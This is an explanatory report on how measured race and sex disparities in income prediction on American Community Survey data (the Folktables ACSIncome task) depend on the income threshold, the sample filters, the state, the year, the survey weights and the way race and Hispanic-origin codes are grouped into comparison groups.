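# Fairness across race and sex groups in income prediction from American census data: how group definitions change the measured disparities

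## Census income data, Folktables and the basic fairness measures

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether prediction methods treat groups of people differently, for instance whether a model wrongly predicts a low income for well-paid women more often than for well-paid men. Measuring such a difference requires records of real people that give each person's race and sex, some facts to predict from, and the true outcome. The American Community Survey (ACS), a large annual household survey by the US Census Bureau, provides all of these. Predicting from a person's ACS record whether their yearly income exceeds $50,000 has become a standard test.

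The test measures a disparity, which is a gap between groups in how often the model predicts a high income, or in how often it does so for people who actually have one. The size of the disparity depends on the model, the data and how the researcher defines the groups. The researcher can group people by race, sex or both, and can keep small race categories separate, merge them or drop them.

### The survey and its public file

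The Census Bureau sends the ACS to about 3.5 million households a year. The questions cover topics such as income, education, work, housing, language and disability, and federal law requires people to answer. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the income task, counts this requirement as a strength because it keeps response rates high and the sample representative, whereas some well-known machine learning datasets were assembled ad hoc and have skewed representation.

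A fairness test requires individual records, because the researcher has to run a model on each person and then sort people into groups the researcher chooses. The ACS tables that the Bureau publishes have fixed categories, so they can't be used for this. The Bureau releases a portion of the individual records as the Public Use Microdata Sample (PUMS). According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding and Using the American Community Survey Public Use Microdata Sample Files* (2021), the sample holds about two-thirds of the survey's responses. A one-year file covers roughly 1% of the population and a five-year file roughly 5%, with about 250 variables for each person.

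To protect privacy, the Census Bureau removes names and addresses and truncates extreme values of some variables. It also swaps a small number of records with similar ones from neighbouring areas, and it identifies no place smaller than a Public Use Microdata Area, a district of at least 100,000 people. Estimates from the file can therefore differ slightly from the published tables. The Bureau leaves users to judge whether a difference is statistically significant, which is hard when a group has few members.

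Each record also has a weight, which analysts must apply for their estimates to represent the population. Counting every record once gives a figure for the sample, which may differ somewhat from the figure for the American workforce.

Files for later years may hold less detail. On 4 June 2026 the Department of Commerce, which includes the Census Bureau, issued an order on privacy methods. According to *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026) by APDU, an association of data users that opposes the order, the Bureau may only coarsen data (by rounding, merging categories or reporting ranges) or suppress them. The order also bans swapping, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026), which adds that methods of this kind are often the only way to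 release data as detailed as ACS microdata.

The Census Bureau (2026) set 29 October 2026 as the release date for the main 2025 tables. The Census State Data Centers (2026) reported that the Bureau's schedule still had no date for the 2025 PUMS in mid-October. The order matters because nobody outside the Bureau can split a race category that the Bureau merged before release.

### From UCI Adult to Folktables

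Predicting whether a person's income exceeds $50,000 is a stand-in for the predictions lenders and employers need, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan or do a job well. No lender or employer runs this exact model, since the income prediction itself is of little use to them. Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) use the task as a stand-in in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, where they ask the reader to imagine a bank that makes this prediction about its clients and may not disadvantage them by gender.

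Predicting income from census data has several advantages as a stand-in for institutional decisions. The records resemble the administrative tables that institutions keep, and a high income is an outcome people want. Everyone's actual income is also recorded, so a researcher can count the model's errors in each group. Ding and colleagues state that they use census data to compare methods, not to study income inequality itself. A gap between groups on this task is evidence of how a method behaves on this kind of data, not a measurement of discrimination in the American labour market.

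The practice of predicting income comes from an older dataset, UCI Adult, named after the University of California, Irvine repository that hosts it. It has 48,842 records of 14 attributes each, and its documentation gave the source only as the "1994 Census database". The earliest fairness paper that Ding and colleagues found using it dates from 2009, and used it partly because it recorded sensitive attributes such as sex and race. By 2021, more than 300 fairness papers had used it.

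Ding and colleagues looked for the source of UCI Adult in a 1994 supplement to the Current Population Survey, a separate and much smaller Census Bureau survey of about 60,000 households a month. The supplement had more than 400 candidate variables. For each column of UCI Adult, they looked for a variable that, together with the columns already matched, reproduced the data exactly in every row. They found exact matches for 13 of the 15 columns and a near match for a fourteenth, which gave them a reconstruction of 49,531 records. The reconstruction included people's actual incomes, which UCI Adult had reduced to "above" or "below" $50,000, so they could change the income threshold and show that the measured disparities depend on it.

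UCI Adult was also old, thinly documented and awkwardly coded. To replace it, the same researchers released Folktables, a Python package that turns PUMS records into ready-made prediction tasks. According to the package's page at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the name was coined for tabular data about individuals. The tasks cover income, public health insurance, employment, moving house and long commutes, and users can also define their own. The first release covered the fifty states and Puerto Rico for each year from 2014 to 2018, giving 255 datasets per task.

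### The ACSIncome task

ACSIncome is the Folktables task of predicting whether a working person's yearly income exceeds $50,000. The label is 1 if the person's total income is above $50,000 and 0 otherwise. A model predicts it from ten features:

| PUMS code | Feature | Values |
|---|---|---|
| AGEP | Age | Whole years, up to 99 |
| COW | Class of worker | 9 categories, such as private for-profit employee or federal employee |
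| SCHL | Educational attainment | 24 levels, from no schooling to a doctorate |
| MAR | Marital status | 5 categories |
| OCCP | Occupation | More than 500 codes |
| POBP | Place of birth | More than 200 codes, for US states and countries |
| RELP | Relationship to the householder | 18 categories |
| WKHP | Usual weekly hours of work over the past year | 1 to 99 |
| SEX | Sex | 2 codes |
| RAC1P | Race | 9 codes |

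Four filters decide who is in the data. A person must be older than 16, must usually have worked at least one hour a week in the past year, must have had an income above $100, and must have a survey weight of at least 1. The text of *Retiring Adult* gives the income filter as "at least $100" and its appendix as greater than 100. For the 2018 data this makes no difference: the lowest income in the copy that Fairlearn's *ACSIncome* page describes is $104. (Fairlearn is an open-source fairness toolkit that offers the dataset ready to load.)

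The definition of a working person is broad. A student who works a few hours in a shop counts the same as a full-time surgeon, so a group's share of high earners reflects how many hours its members work as well as their hourly pay.

Race and sex are among the ten features, so a model trained in the standard way receives them directly. Deleting the two columns would not remove all information about race and sex. Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, point out that other columns can act as proxies, as a zip code can for race. Occupation and place of birth are obvious candidates here.

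The task has 1,664,500 records for the whole country in 2018. Ding and colleagues reported the accuracy of three prediction methods on it in 2021. Guessing "not above $50,000" for everyone is right 63.1% of the time, so about 37% of the people in the data earn more than that. Logistic regression, which adds up the features with fitted weights and converts the sum into a probability, reaches 77.1%. Gradient boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of those before it, reach 79.7%.

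The best of the three still gets one person in five wrong. Ding and colleagues conjecture that a well-tuned model of this type is near the lowest error any method could achieve on their datasets, because people with identical records have different incomes. If they are right, larger samples will not eliminate the errors, and the open question is which groups the errors affect.

Those accuracies are now five years old, and the methods have changed more than the data since then. In 2026, Kenfack and colleagues tested tabular foundation models, large pretrained networks that make predictions for a new table from labelled examples without training on that table. They built 120 fairness tasks from the 2018 survey data in Folktables by combining its five prediction problems with three sensitive attributes (gender, age and race) and eight states. The two strongest off-the-shelf foundation models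 had the highest average accuracy in the comparison but were among the least fair. The researchers also trained a version with a fairness objective, which improved the fairness measures by 32 to 75% relative to the strongest of these models and lost 2 to 11% in accuracy.

The 2018 file remains a common choice even though the Census Bureau has since released one for 2024. Fairlearn's copy is from 2018, as is the California portion of 195,665 records that Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2024) describe in *ACSIncome*. A companion package, folktexts, rewrites the same survey records as text and multiple-choice questions so that researchers can give the tasks to language models.

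### Base rates, selection rates and the two gaps

A few quantities describe most of the disparities researchers report on ACSIncome. Let Y be 1 if a person's true income is above the threshold and 0 if not, let Ŷ be the model's prediction of Y, and let G be the person's group.

- The base rate of group g is P(Y = 1 | G = g), the share of the group whose true income is above the threshold. It involves no model.
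- The selection rate of group g is P(Ŷ = 1 | G = g), the share of the group that the model predicts to be above the threshold.
- The true positive rate (TPR) of group g is P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = g). Among the people in the group who are truly above the threshold, it is the share that the model predicts to be above it.
- The demographic parity gap between groups a and b is P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b), the difference between their selection rates. Some writers call it the statistical parity difference.
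- The equal opportunity gap between groups a and b is P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = b), the difference between their true positive rates.

Suppose a test set contains two groups of 20 people each, with these invented counts:

| | Group A | Group B | Gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 20 | |
| Truly above $50,000 | 10 | 5 | |
| Predicted above | 9 | 4 | |
| Predicted above and truly above | 8 | 3 | |
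| Base rate | 10/20 = 50% | 5/20 = 25% | 25 points |
| Selection rate | 9/20 = 45% | 4/20 = 20% | 25 points (demographic parity gap) |
| True positive rate | 8/10 = 80% | 3/5 = 60% | 20 points (equal opportunity gap) |

If the model correctly classifies one more of group B's five high earners and nothing else changes, group B's true positive rate rises to 4/5, or 80%, and the equal opportunity gap disappears. Its selection rate rises only to 5/20, or 25%, so a demographic parity gap of 20 points remains. One changed prediction reduces the equal opportunity gap by 20 points but the demographic parity gap by only 5, because the true positive rate has only the high earners in its denominator. That denominator can be very small in a small group with a low base rate.

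The two measures also disagree about what a good model looks like. A perfect model, with every prediction correct, would have an equal opportunity gap of zero. Its demographic parity gap would be 25 points, exactly the difference in base rates. Some algebra shows why. Call the share of people below the threshold whom the model wrongly predicts to be above it the false positive rate (FPR). Then, for any group,

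selection rate = TPR × base rate + FPR × (1 − base rate).

In group A, the false positive rate is 1/10, and the formula gives a selection rate of 0.80 × 0.50 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.45. In group B, the false positive rate is 1/15, which gives 0.60 × 0.25 + 0.067 × 0.75 = 0.20. If group B had group A's TPR of 80% and FPR of 10%, its selection rate would be 27.5%. Split this way, 17.5 points of the 25-point gap in selection rates come from the difference in base rates and 7.5 from the difference in the model's error rates.

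Which gap to report is partly a question of values. Le Quy and colleagues describe demographic parity as the statistical counterpart of disparate impact, the legal doctrine under which a practice can be discriminatory because of its unequal results. They say its main weakness is that it ignores the true outcomes. Equal opportunity uses those outcomes, but it treats the recorded incomes as the right standard. If one group earns less because employers underpay it, a model can reproduce that shortfall and still have no equal opportunity gap. Equal opportunity also ignores mistakes about people below the income threshold, which equalized odds, a stricter criterion, counts. Le Quy and colleagues measure violations of equalized odds by adding the absolute gap in false positive rates to the absolute gap in true positive rates, which comes to about 23 points in the first version of the example.

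Ding and colleagues note, citing an earlier proof, that when groups have different base rates (here, the share of people with a high income), an imperfect model cannot both have equal error rates across groups and be calibrated. In a calibrated model, for example, 70% of the people given a 70% chance of a high income have one, whatever their group.

Ding and colleagues compared White and Black people in the 2018 ACSIncome data. Their boosted trees had a true positive rate of 66.5% for White people and 51.7% for Black people, an equal opportunity gap of 14.8 points. In a separate experiment, the demographic parity gap was 17.7 points. The equal opportunity gap on the reconstructed 1994 data was smaller, at 11.5 points, even though the 2018 sample is more than thirty times as large and comes from a supposedly more equal time. The comparison is rough because $50,000 was a much higher income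 in 1994 than in 2018.

Studies can also calculate measures with the same name differently. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky, 2022) uses the 2018 California records and defines a group's true positive rate as the average probability that the model assigns to the group's true high earners. The paper averages probabilities because fairness measures are very sensitive to the cutoff that turns a probability into a yes or a no. Its gaps are not directly comparable with gaps in the share of people predicted to earn above the threshold.

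The White–Black figures use two of the nine race codes and combine men and women. The best-known argument for a finer division comes from law. In 1989 the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term "intersectionality" in arguing that American courts that consider race and sex one at a time can miss discrimination against Black women. For example, an employer that hires Black men and White women but no Black women could answer a charge of race discrimination by pointing to the Black men on its staff, and a charge of sex discrimination by pointing to the White women. Wang and colleagues apply this argument to prediction. A classifier can be fair by race and fair by gender and still be unfair to an intersectional group, meaning one defined by both. They examined 26 widely cited papers proposing fairness algorithms and found that only 7 reported results on more than one such attribute.

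## Fixing the income threshold, the filters, the state and the year

Before defining any groups, a researcher chooses what income counts as high, which records to leave out, which states to include and which year of data to use. Each choice can change the measured gap between White and Black people, or between men and women, even if the groups stay the same. A comparison of two ways of grouping people is therefore only informative if the researcher holds these choices fixed.

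### The income threshold

UCI Adult uses an income threshold of $50,000, which was high in 1994, when the US median was $26,000. Ding and colleagues calculated that about 24% of all people had individual incomes above $50,000, but only about 12% of Black people and 11% of women.

A standard logistic regression was right for 85% of all people in the dataset, 91.4% of Black people and 92.7% of women, although models more often do worse on historically disadvantaged groups. The higher accuracy for these two groups comes mostly from the $50,000 threshold. Predicting "not above $50,000" for everyone would already be right for about 88% of Black people and 89% of women, against 76% of people overall. The logistic regression improved on that by roughly 9 points overall and by less than 4 points for either group.

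Ding and colleagues tested how far such results depended on the threshold by varying it from $6,000 to about $70,000 in their reconstruction of the 1994 data. At each value they relabelled the records, trained boosted trees, and measured accuracy and both fairness gaps on 13,755 test records. All three measures changed substantially with the threshold. The researchers concluded that in many cases the $50,000 threshold understates and misrepresents the broader picture.

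Some of the change in the demographic parity gap is expected, because that gap partly reflects the difference in base rates. Nearly everyone is above a very low threshold and hardly anyone is above a very high one, so base rates can't differ much at either extreme. The equal opportunity gap can still be large there, because it compares shares of the high earners only, however few there are.

The equal opportunity gap is hard to measure when a group has few high earners. Suppose Black people are a tenth of the test records, or about 1,375 people. If 12% of them are above the threshold, their true positive rate is calculated from 165 people, and a measured rate of 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 8 points. If a higher threshold leaves only 3% above it, the rate is calculated from 41 people and the margin grows to about 15 points. The margin for the selection rate, which uses all 1,375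 people, stays below 3 points at any threshold. In the actual experiment, the confidence intervals for the equal opportunity gap became so wide at high thresholds that Ding and colleagues could not meaningfully compare methods for closing it.

The threshold also affected how much accuracy was lost when the researchers removed the demographic parity gap. They applied three methods, and the loss was considerably larger near $25,000 than near $50,000. With the method that builds the constraint into training, the equal opportunity gap rose steadily as the threshold went up. A ranking of the methods at $50,000 may therefore not hold at $25,000.

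ACSIncome kept the $50,000 threshold so that it could replace UCI Adult. In the 2018 data, $50,000 is at about the 63rd percentile of income for people in the task, so the threshold is less extreme than it was in 1994. Users can change the threshold in Folktables or set their own with Fairlearn, which supplies each person's income in dollars.

Small changes to the threshold rule can also change people's labels. The U.S. Census Bureau rounds incomes between $1,000 and $49,999 to the nearest hundred dollars and larger ones to the nearest thousand, according to its *2019 ACS 1-Year PUMS Files ReadMe* (2020). A person whose only income is a salary of $50,400 therefore appears in the file at $50,000. ACSIncome requires more than $50,000, so this person counts as below the threshold. Changing "more than" to "at least" would relabel everyone recorded at exactly $50,000, which is also a round number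 that people are likely to report. ACSIncome also does not apply ADJINC, the file's factor for converting incomes to the dollars of the survey year. Applying any factor above 1 would move everyone recorded at exactly $50,000 over the threshold.

### The filters

The standard ACSIncome filters leave out people who did not work in the past year and people with incomes of $100 or less. Lucchesi, Kuhnert and colleagues (2022), in *Smallset Timelines*, tested how much such decisions matter. Their paper introduces a way to draw the steps of preparing a dataset as a series of small tables, and income prediction is one of its case studies. They took 2015 records from California, Connecticut and Utah and prepared them in four ways:

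| Setting | Filters | California threshold | Connecticut threshold | Utah threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| default-50K | All four standard filters | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| default-median | All four standard filters | $36,000 | $45,000 | $31,100 |
| validity-match | Age and survey weight only | $36,000 | $45,000 | $31,100 |
| validity-median | Age and survey weight only | $22,500 | $30,200 | $23,500 |

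The two "median" settings set the threshold at the median income of the filtered sample, so about half the people are above it. The two "validity" settings drop the filters on hours and income. The argument for dropping them is that a model could also be used to predict the income of people who did not work or who reported a loss.

Dropping the two filters increases the California sample from 187,475 people to 299,619. Women are 58% of the people added, and their share of the sample rises from 47% to 51%. With the threshold held at $36,000, the share of women above it falls from 43.8% to 29.4%. These figures imply that only about one in ten of the added women had an income above $36,000.

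For each state and setting, Lucchesi and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 80% of the records and measured the gaps between men and women on the rest. In Utah, the equal opportunity gap under default-50K differed significantly from the gaps under the other three settings, but the settings made much less difference in Connecticut. The demographic parity gap differed significantly across settings in California but not in Connecticut or Utah.

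The medians may explain part of the contrast between Utah and Connecticut. Connecticut's median income was $45,000, so lowering the threshold from $50,000 to the median changed relatively few labels. Utah's median was only $31,100, so $50,000 was a high income there.

Sample size probably matters as well. Under the standard filters, the test set had about 37,500 records in California, 3,900 in Connecticut and 3,000 in Utah. A change that is clear in California could be indistinguishable from noise in the other two states, so the lack of a significant difference there is only weak evidence that the settings don't matter.

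Dropping the income filter adds back only people below the threshold, so for a given model it can change a group's selection rate but not its true positive rate. Dropping the hours filter also adds back some high earners, such as retired people with large pensions, so it can change both rates. Retraining the model on the new sample, as Lucchesi and colleagues did, can change either rate again.

Whether a filter biases a result depends on the population the result is supposed to describe. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, analysed how systematically leaving people out of a sample affects the best possible model for that sample, when the model also uses group membership. If the chance of being in the sample depends only on the model's features or only on group membership, the model's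 scores remain accurate for every group in the wider population. If that chance depends on the outcome together with a feature or with group membership, the same score may correspond to different chances of a high income in different groups.

The standard filters select people by age and hours worked, which are features, and by income, which determines the outcome. This is fine for a claim about working people with incomes above $100, because the filters define that population. The result of Pfohl and colleagues doesn't guarantee that the filters are harmless for a claim about all adults. The income filter may do little harm in practice, since most people who work have incomes well above $100. The hours filter is a bigger concern, because it removes everyone who didn't work from the training data.

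### One state or the whole country

Ding and colleagues trained a separate model on each state's 2018 records and tested it in the other 49 states. Accuracy and the demographic parity gap by race could each rise or fall in the new state, in ways that were hard to predict. They also chose a separate cutoff for each racial group to remove the gap in the training state, but the adjusted model could still have a gap in another state.

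This is unsurprising given how the adjustment works. Suppose that in one state a cutoff of 50% for White people and 40% for Black people selects 30% of each group. In a second state, where more Black workers have degrees, the same cutoffs might select 38% of Black people and still select 30% of White people, producing an 8-point gap in the other direction.

The effect of an adjustment also varied by state. Learned fair representations, a method that re-encodes the records before training, reduced the demographic parity gap by about 10 points in some states and by almost nothing in others. Separate cutoffs lowered accuracy by less than 1 point in some states and by nearly 5 in others.

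Even for the country as a whole, a researcher can train one national model or a separate model for each state and then combine the predictions. Ding and colleagues did both, and measured the gap in selection rates between White and Black people:

| | One national model | Separate state models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.7% | 82.8% |
| Gap, no adjustment | 17.7 points | 16.9 points |
| Gap, learned fair representations | 16.6 points | 14.0 points |

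The gaps in the unadjusted models differ by 0.8 points, although the groups and the measure are the same. Each gap has a 95% margin of error of 0.2 points, so the difference is unlikely to be sampling noise. The national model may be less accurate because the ten ACSIncome features do not include the state where a person lives, so it can't take local pay levels into account.

A national gap also reflects where people live. Suppose a model selects 40% of both groups in one state and 20% of both groups in another. If 60% of White people and 40% of Black people live in the first state, the model selects 32% of White people and 28% of Black people overall, a gap of 4 percentage points even though neither state has one. A researcher who reports only the national figure can't distinguish a gap caused by where people live from a gap within each state.

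The meaning of "national" also varies. In ACSIncome it means the fifty states and Puerto Rico, while the Census Bureau's national file includes the District of Columbia and leaves Puerto Rico in a separate file. Rebuilding the task from the Bureau's national file therefore produces a slightly different set of people.

### From one year to the next

The gaps were much more stable over time than across states. Ding and colleagues trained models on the national data for 2014 and tested them on each year from 2014 to 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, but the demographic parity and equal opportunity gaps stayed essentially constant. Models adjusted to have no demographic parity gap in 2014 still had none in 2018. The researchers did not explain why the gaps varied less by year than by state.

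Five consecutive years of economic growth are a fairly mild test, and the result provides little evidence about how a model trained in 2018 would perform after the pandemic. Changes in coding may also explain part of the fall in accuracy. The Bureau merged some categories of occupation and place of birth in 2017 to protect privacy, and updated the occupation codes in 2018. Both variables are ACSIncome features, so the 2018 data would have included some codes that were not in the 2014 training data.

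A threshold of $50,000 becomes easier to reach as wages rise with inflation, so two studies that use it in different years split the income distribution at different points. A researcher comparing years can adjust the threshold for inflation, which holds purchasing power fixed, or set it at the same percentile each year, which holds relative position fixed.

### Survey weights

Each person's record has a survey weight, PWGTP, which is roughly the number of people in the population it represents. A one-year file covers about 1% of the population, so the average weight is about 100. Weights vary because the Bureau samples some households at higher rates than others, and because some kinds of people are less likely to respond.

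To estimate a selection rate for the population, the researcher adds up the weights of the people in the group whom the model selects and divides by the total weight of the group:

weighted selection rate = Σ wᵢŶᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight of person i and Ŷᵢ is the model's prediction for that person (1 or 0). The weighted true positive rate uses the same formula but includes only people whose true income is above the threshold.

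Suppose a group has 100 test records. Sixty have a weight of 80, and the model selects 12 of them. The other 40 have a weight of 160, and the model selects 16. The same predictions give an unweighted selection rate of 28/100, or 28%, and a weighted rate of (12 × 80 + 16 × 160) / (60 × 80 + 40 × 160), or about 31%.

Ignoring the weights is reasonable when a study only compares methods on the same records. It's a problem when the study makes a claim about the population, for example that a model would select a certain share of Black workers in the United States.

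Survey weights are easy to forget in the standard task, ACSIncome, because it uses them only to filter records, not as a feature. OpenML, a site where researchers share datasets, has a copy of the 2018 data with the ten features, the target and a state code, but no weights. A researcher who starts from that copy would have to get the weights from the Census Bureau's file.

Weights also matter for estimating uncertainty. Each record has 80 further "replicate" weights, which simulate how the estimate might have varied with a different sample. To use them for a fairness gap, the researcher first calculates the gap x with the main weight, and then recalculates it with each replicate weight to get x₁ to x₈₀. The variance is

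(4/80) × Σ (xᵣ − x)²,

where the sum runs over all 80 replicates. The standard error is the square root of the variance, and multiplying it by 1.645 gives the Bureau's usual 90% margin of error. With a trained model held fixed, this only requires recalculating the rates.

Ding et al. and Lucchesi et al. instead used Newcombe intervals, a standard method for the difference between two proportions. This method treats every record as an independent draw, but the ACS samples whole households, and people who live together often share a race and have similar backgrounds. The published intervals may therefore understate the uncertainty about the population, especially for gaps by race.

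The U.S. Census Bureau has also offered a simpler approximation based on published "design factors", but 2024 is the last year for which it will publish them (*2024 ACS PUMS Estimates*, 2026).

### Using files from after 2018

The published definition of ACSIncome does not run unchanged on files from 2019 onwards, because one of its ten features is missing. In the 2019 file, the Bureau replaced RELP, which records a person's relationship to the householder, with RELSHIPP. The new variable distinguishes opposite-sex from same-sex spouses and partners and numbers its categories differently. Renaming the column is not enough, because the new codes would be incorrect inputs for a model trained on the old ones.

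*acs_relshipp_to_relp*, a utility from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, converts the new codes to the old ones. A researcher can also use Folktables to define a version of ACSIncome with the new variable. Both approaches work, but neither produces quite the standard task.

Several other changes affect anyone extending the series. The state code was called ST in the 2019 file but STATE in the 2023 file, according to *US2023A_STATE*, a page from IPUMS USA, which redistributes census microdata. The series also breaks at 2020, when poor response rates during the pandemic led the Bureau to cancel its normal one-year release and publish experimental estimates instead, according to Census Reporter's *Update on 2020 Census Data Availability*.

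Race codes may also change. The U.S. Census Bureau expects the new federal standard on race and ethnicity to affect nearly every step of the survey, from the questions to the published data, according to *ACS NSC*, its plan for applying the standard.

The 2024 one-year file came out on 4 December 2025, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *2024 Data Release Schedule* (2025). The five-year file for 2020 to 2024 followed on 5 March 2026 (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026). A five-year file has about five times as many records, which helps with small groups, but its incomes come from different years, so the researcher should apply the inflation factor to them before comparing them with a single threshold.

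### Settings to record

Results can differ even within a single paper. Ding and colleagues report accuracies of 79.7%, 80.8% and 81.7% for boosted trees on the national 2018 task. For the first figure, they used at most 100,000 records from each state, which removes almost half of California's, and the software's default model settings. They list 1,599,229 records for the second, compared with 1,664,500 for the full task. For the third they used different model settings from the first. Another person would need the following information to rebuild a sample and check a gap:

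- the year of the file, whether it covers one year or five, and whether it came from the Census Bureau, Folktables or another copy
- the states included, the treatment of the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico, and any limit on the number of records per state
- every filter, written as an exact inequality, with the number of people in each group before and after filtering
- the income threshold in dollars, whether the rule is "more than" or "at least", and whether the researcher adjusted incomes for inflation
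- for a threshold set at the median, the sample used to calculate it and whether the calculation was weighted
- the features, including which relationship variable and occupation codes they use, and the treatment of missing values
- how the researcher divided the records into training and test sets, with the random seed
- the type of model and its settings, the cutoff for predicting a high income, and whether there is one national model or one for each state
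- whether the researcher used survey weights in training, in calculating the gaps and in estimating their uncertainty

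## Turning census race and sex codes into groups

The survey file gives each person a race code and a sex code, but it doesn't define the groups for a fairness test. Combining all nine race codes with both sex codes gives 18 intersectional groups, though most published results use far fewer.

### The race and sex codes

The race variable, RAC1P, has nine values. "Alone" means that the person reported no other race.

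| Code | Category | Who has this code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | White alone | People who reported only White, including most people of Middle Eastern or North African origin |
| 2 | Black or African American alone | People who reported only Black or African American |
| 3 | American Indian alone | People who named an American Indian tribe |
| 4 | Alaska Native alone | People who named an Alaska Native tribe |
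| 5 | American Indian or Alaska Native, other | People who named tribes of both kinds, or no particular tribe |
| 6 | Asian alone | People who reported only Asian |
| 7 | Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander alone | People who reported only this category |
| 8 | Some Other Race alone | People whose only answer fits none of the categories above |
| 9 | Two or More Races | Everyone who reported more than one race |

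The SEX variable is 1 for male and 2 for female. The file doesn't record gender identity, although many fairness papers call this variable "gender".

Federal statistics normally treat American Indians and Alaska Natives as one category, but RAC1P splits them into three codes according to the tribe they name on the form. A Navajo woman gets code 3 if she writes "Navajo" and code 5 if she ticks the box but writes nothing. A gap between codes 3 and 5 would therefore partly reflect how people fill in the form, so merging them loses little. The case for keeping Alaska Natives (code 4) separate is stronger, because many of them live in Alaska, where the labour market is unlike that of the other states, but codes 4 and 5 both have far fewer people than code 3.

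"Some Other Race" is one of the larger race categories, and most of the people in it are Hispanic. The race question has no Hispanic box, so some Hispanic people write an answer such as "Mexican" in the space for another race.

Code 9 combines people who may have little in common. Someone who reports Black and White has the same code as someone who reports Asian and Native Hawaiian. The full PUMS file has a yes-or-no column for each race, so a researcher could group everyone who reported Black, alone or with another race. ACSIncome leaves these columns out.

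The size of code 9 also depends on the year. The 2020 census counted 33.8 million people of two or more races, up from 9 million in 2010, and much of the increase came from changes in how the Census Bureau asked about race and coded the answers. The Bureau made similar changes to the ACS in 2020. The group therefore contains different kinds of people in the 2018 and 2023 files, so its gaps in the two files are not comparable.

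### Hispanic origin

The survey asks about Hispanic origin in a separate question and records the answer in the variable HISP. Code 1 means not Hispanic, and codes 2 to 24 give specific origins such as Mexican, Puerto Rican or Cuban. HISP is not one of the ten ACSIncome features, and Folktables returns RAC1P as the default group column for this task. In the task as supplied, most Hispanic people fall under White and Some Other Race and cannot be identified separately, although place of birth helps for those born abroad or in Puerto Rico.

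Pfohl and colleagues used the five-year California file ending in 2018 and added HISP, the variable for Hispanic origin. They put everyone of Hispanic origin into one group, whatever race the person had reported. They kept the race categories for everyone else, but merged American Indians, Alaska Natives and Pacific Islanders into a group called "Other".

Hispanic people were 313,007 of the 950,197 people in the sample, or about a third. Of the Hispanic people, 20.0% had an income above $50,000, compared with 32.7% of Black people and 50.4% of White people. The largest difference in base rates in California is therefore the gap of about 30 points between White and Hispanic people, which a researcher can't measure with RAC1P alone. The default grouping also counts Hispanic people who report their race as White in the White group, which lowers that group's base rate and so affects its comparisons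 with other groups.

Because Hispanic origin takes precedence over race, the combined variable also puts a Black Dominican woman and a White Cuban woman in the same group, so any difference in how a model treats them disappears from the results. Pfohl and colleagues don't say where they put non-Hispanic people with code 8. They probably included them in "Other", since none of the six groups they report fits better.

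A researcher who wants to keep both race and HISP can cross them with sex. Nine races, two sexes and a yes-or-no version of HISP give 36 groups. Using all 24 values of HISP would give 432, most of them tiny or empty.

### How published studies grouped the same codes

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, compared methods for equalising error rates across groups. Their main results include only people from what they describe as the four largest race groups: White, Black, Asian and Some Other Race. This excludes codes 3, 4, 5, 7 and 9, which cover American Indians, Alaska Natives, Pacific Islanders and people of two or more races. They also ran a version with only the two largest groups.

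Their measure of unfairness is the largest difference in true or false positive rates between any two groups. Errors on groups missing from the data, such as Pacific Islanders, don't affect this figure, however large they are. Keeping only the four largest groups may be reasonable for comparing methods, because a group with a few hundred records can make the maximum very unstable. But results from those four groups don't support a claim that a method equalises error rates by race in the United States.

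Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions*, merged small groups instead of dropping them. In 2018 records from twelve western states, they combined the American Indian, Alaska Native and Pacific Islander codes "to avoid minuscule group sizes", which left six race groups. The combined group was still the smallest, with 4,879 of the 214,054 training records (2.3%). Its base rate was 22.9%, compared with 39.8% for the other groups.

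Hsu and colleagues wanted a model's predicted probabilities to be equally reliable for every group, and they scored each method by the group with the least reliable probabilities. They observe that this is often the smallest group, so the decision to merge groups could have determined their main result. Their twelve states include Alaska, Hawaii and New Mexico, which have some of the country's highest shares of Native residents. If the model did badly on the merged group, a reader couldn't tell whether the errors affected Native Hawaiians in Honolulu, Alaska Natives in Anchorage or Navajo workers in New Mexico.

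The same problem arises with the "Other" group in the California data. On ACSIncome, Pfohl and colleagues found evidence that, when the model didn't receive race or ethnicity, people in this group had a different chance of a high income than people overall with the same score. That difference is a good reason to have kept the group in the data, but we can't tell from it for which of the merged populations the scores were inaccurate.

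Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, studied whether fairness methods still work on artificial records generated to protect privacy. One of their datasets was a Utah sample of 16,337 people. They coded race as 1 for "White alone" and 0 for every other race. For ACSIncome they reported fairness by gender only, so the race coding didn't affect which groups they compared. But nobody could use the prepared data to compare Black and Asian workers, because both have the same code. In the California sample, 44.9% of Asian people and 32.7% of Black people earned more than $50,000, a difference that a comparison between White people and everyone else would not show.

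The software partly explains this choice. Angelozzi and Arcolezi used AIF360, an open-source collection of fairness methods that supports only sensitive attributes with two values. They write that extending the study to more groups, or to intersections, would require substantial changes to the measures and methods.

The effect of these decisions is easiest to see by following individual people through the four studies. The people in this table are invented.

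| Person | RAC1P | Cruz and Hardt | Hsu and colleagues | Pfohl and colleagues | Angelozzi and Arcolezi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navajo woman, not Hispanic, who names her tribe | 3 | Dropped | Native American or Pacific Islander | Other | Not White |
| Mexican American man who reports White | 1 | White | White | Hispanic | White |
| Mexican American man who writes "Mexican" as his race | 8 | Other | Some Other Race | Hispanic | Not White |
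| Dominican woman who reports Black | 2 | Black | Black | Hispanic | Not White |
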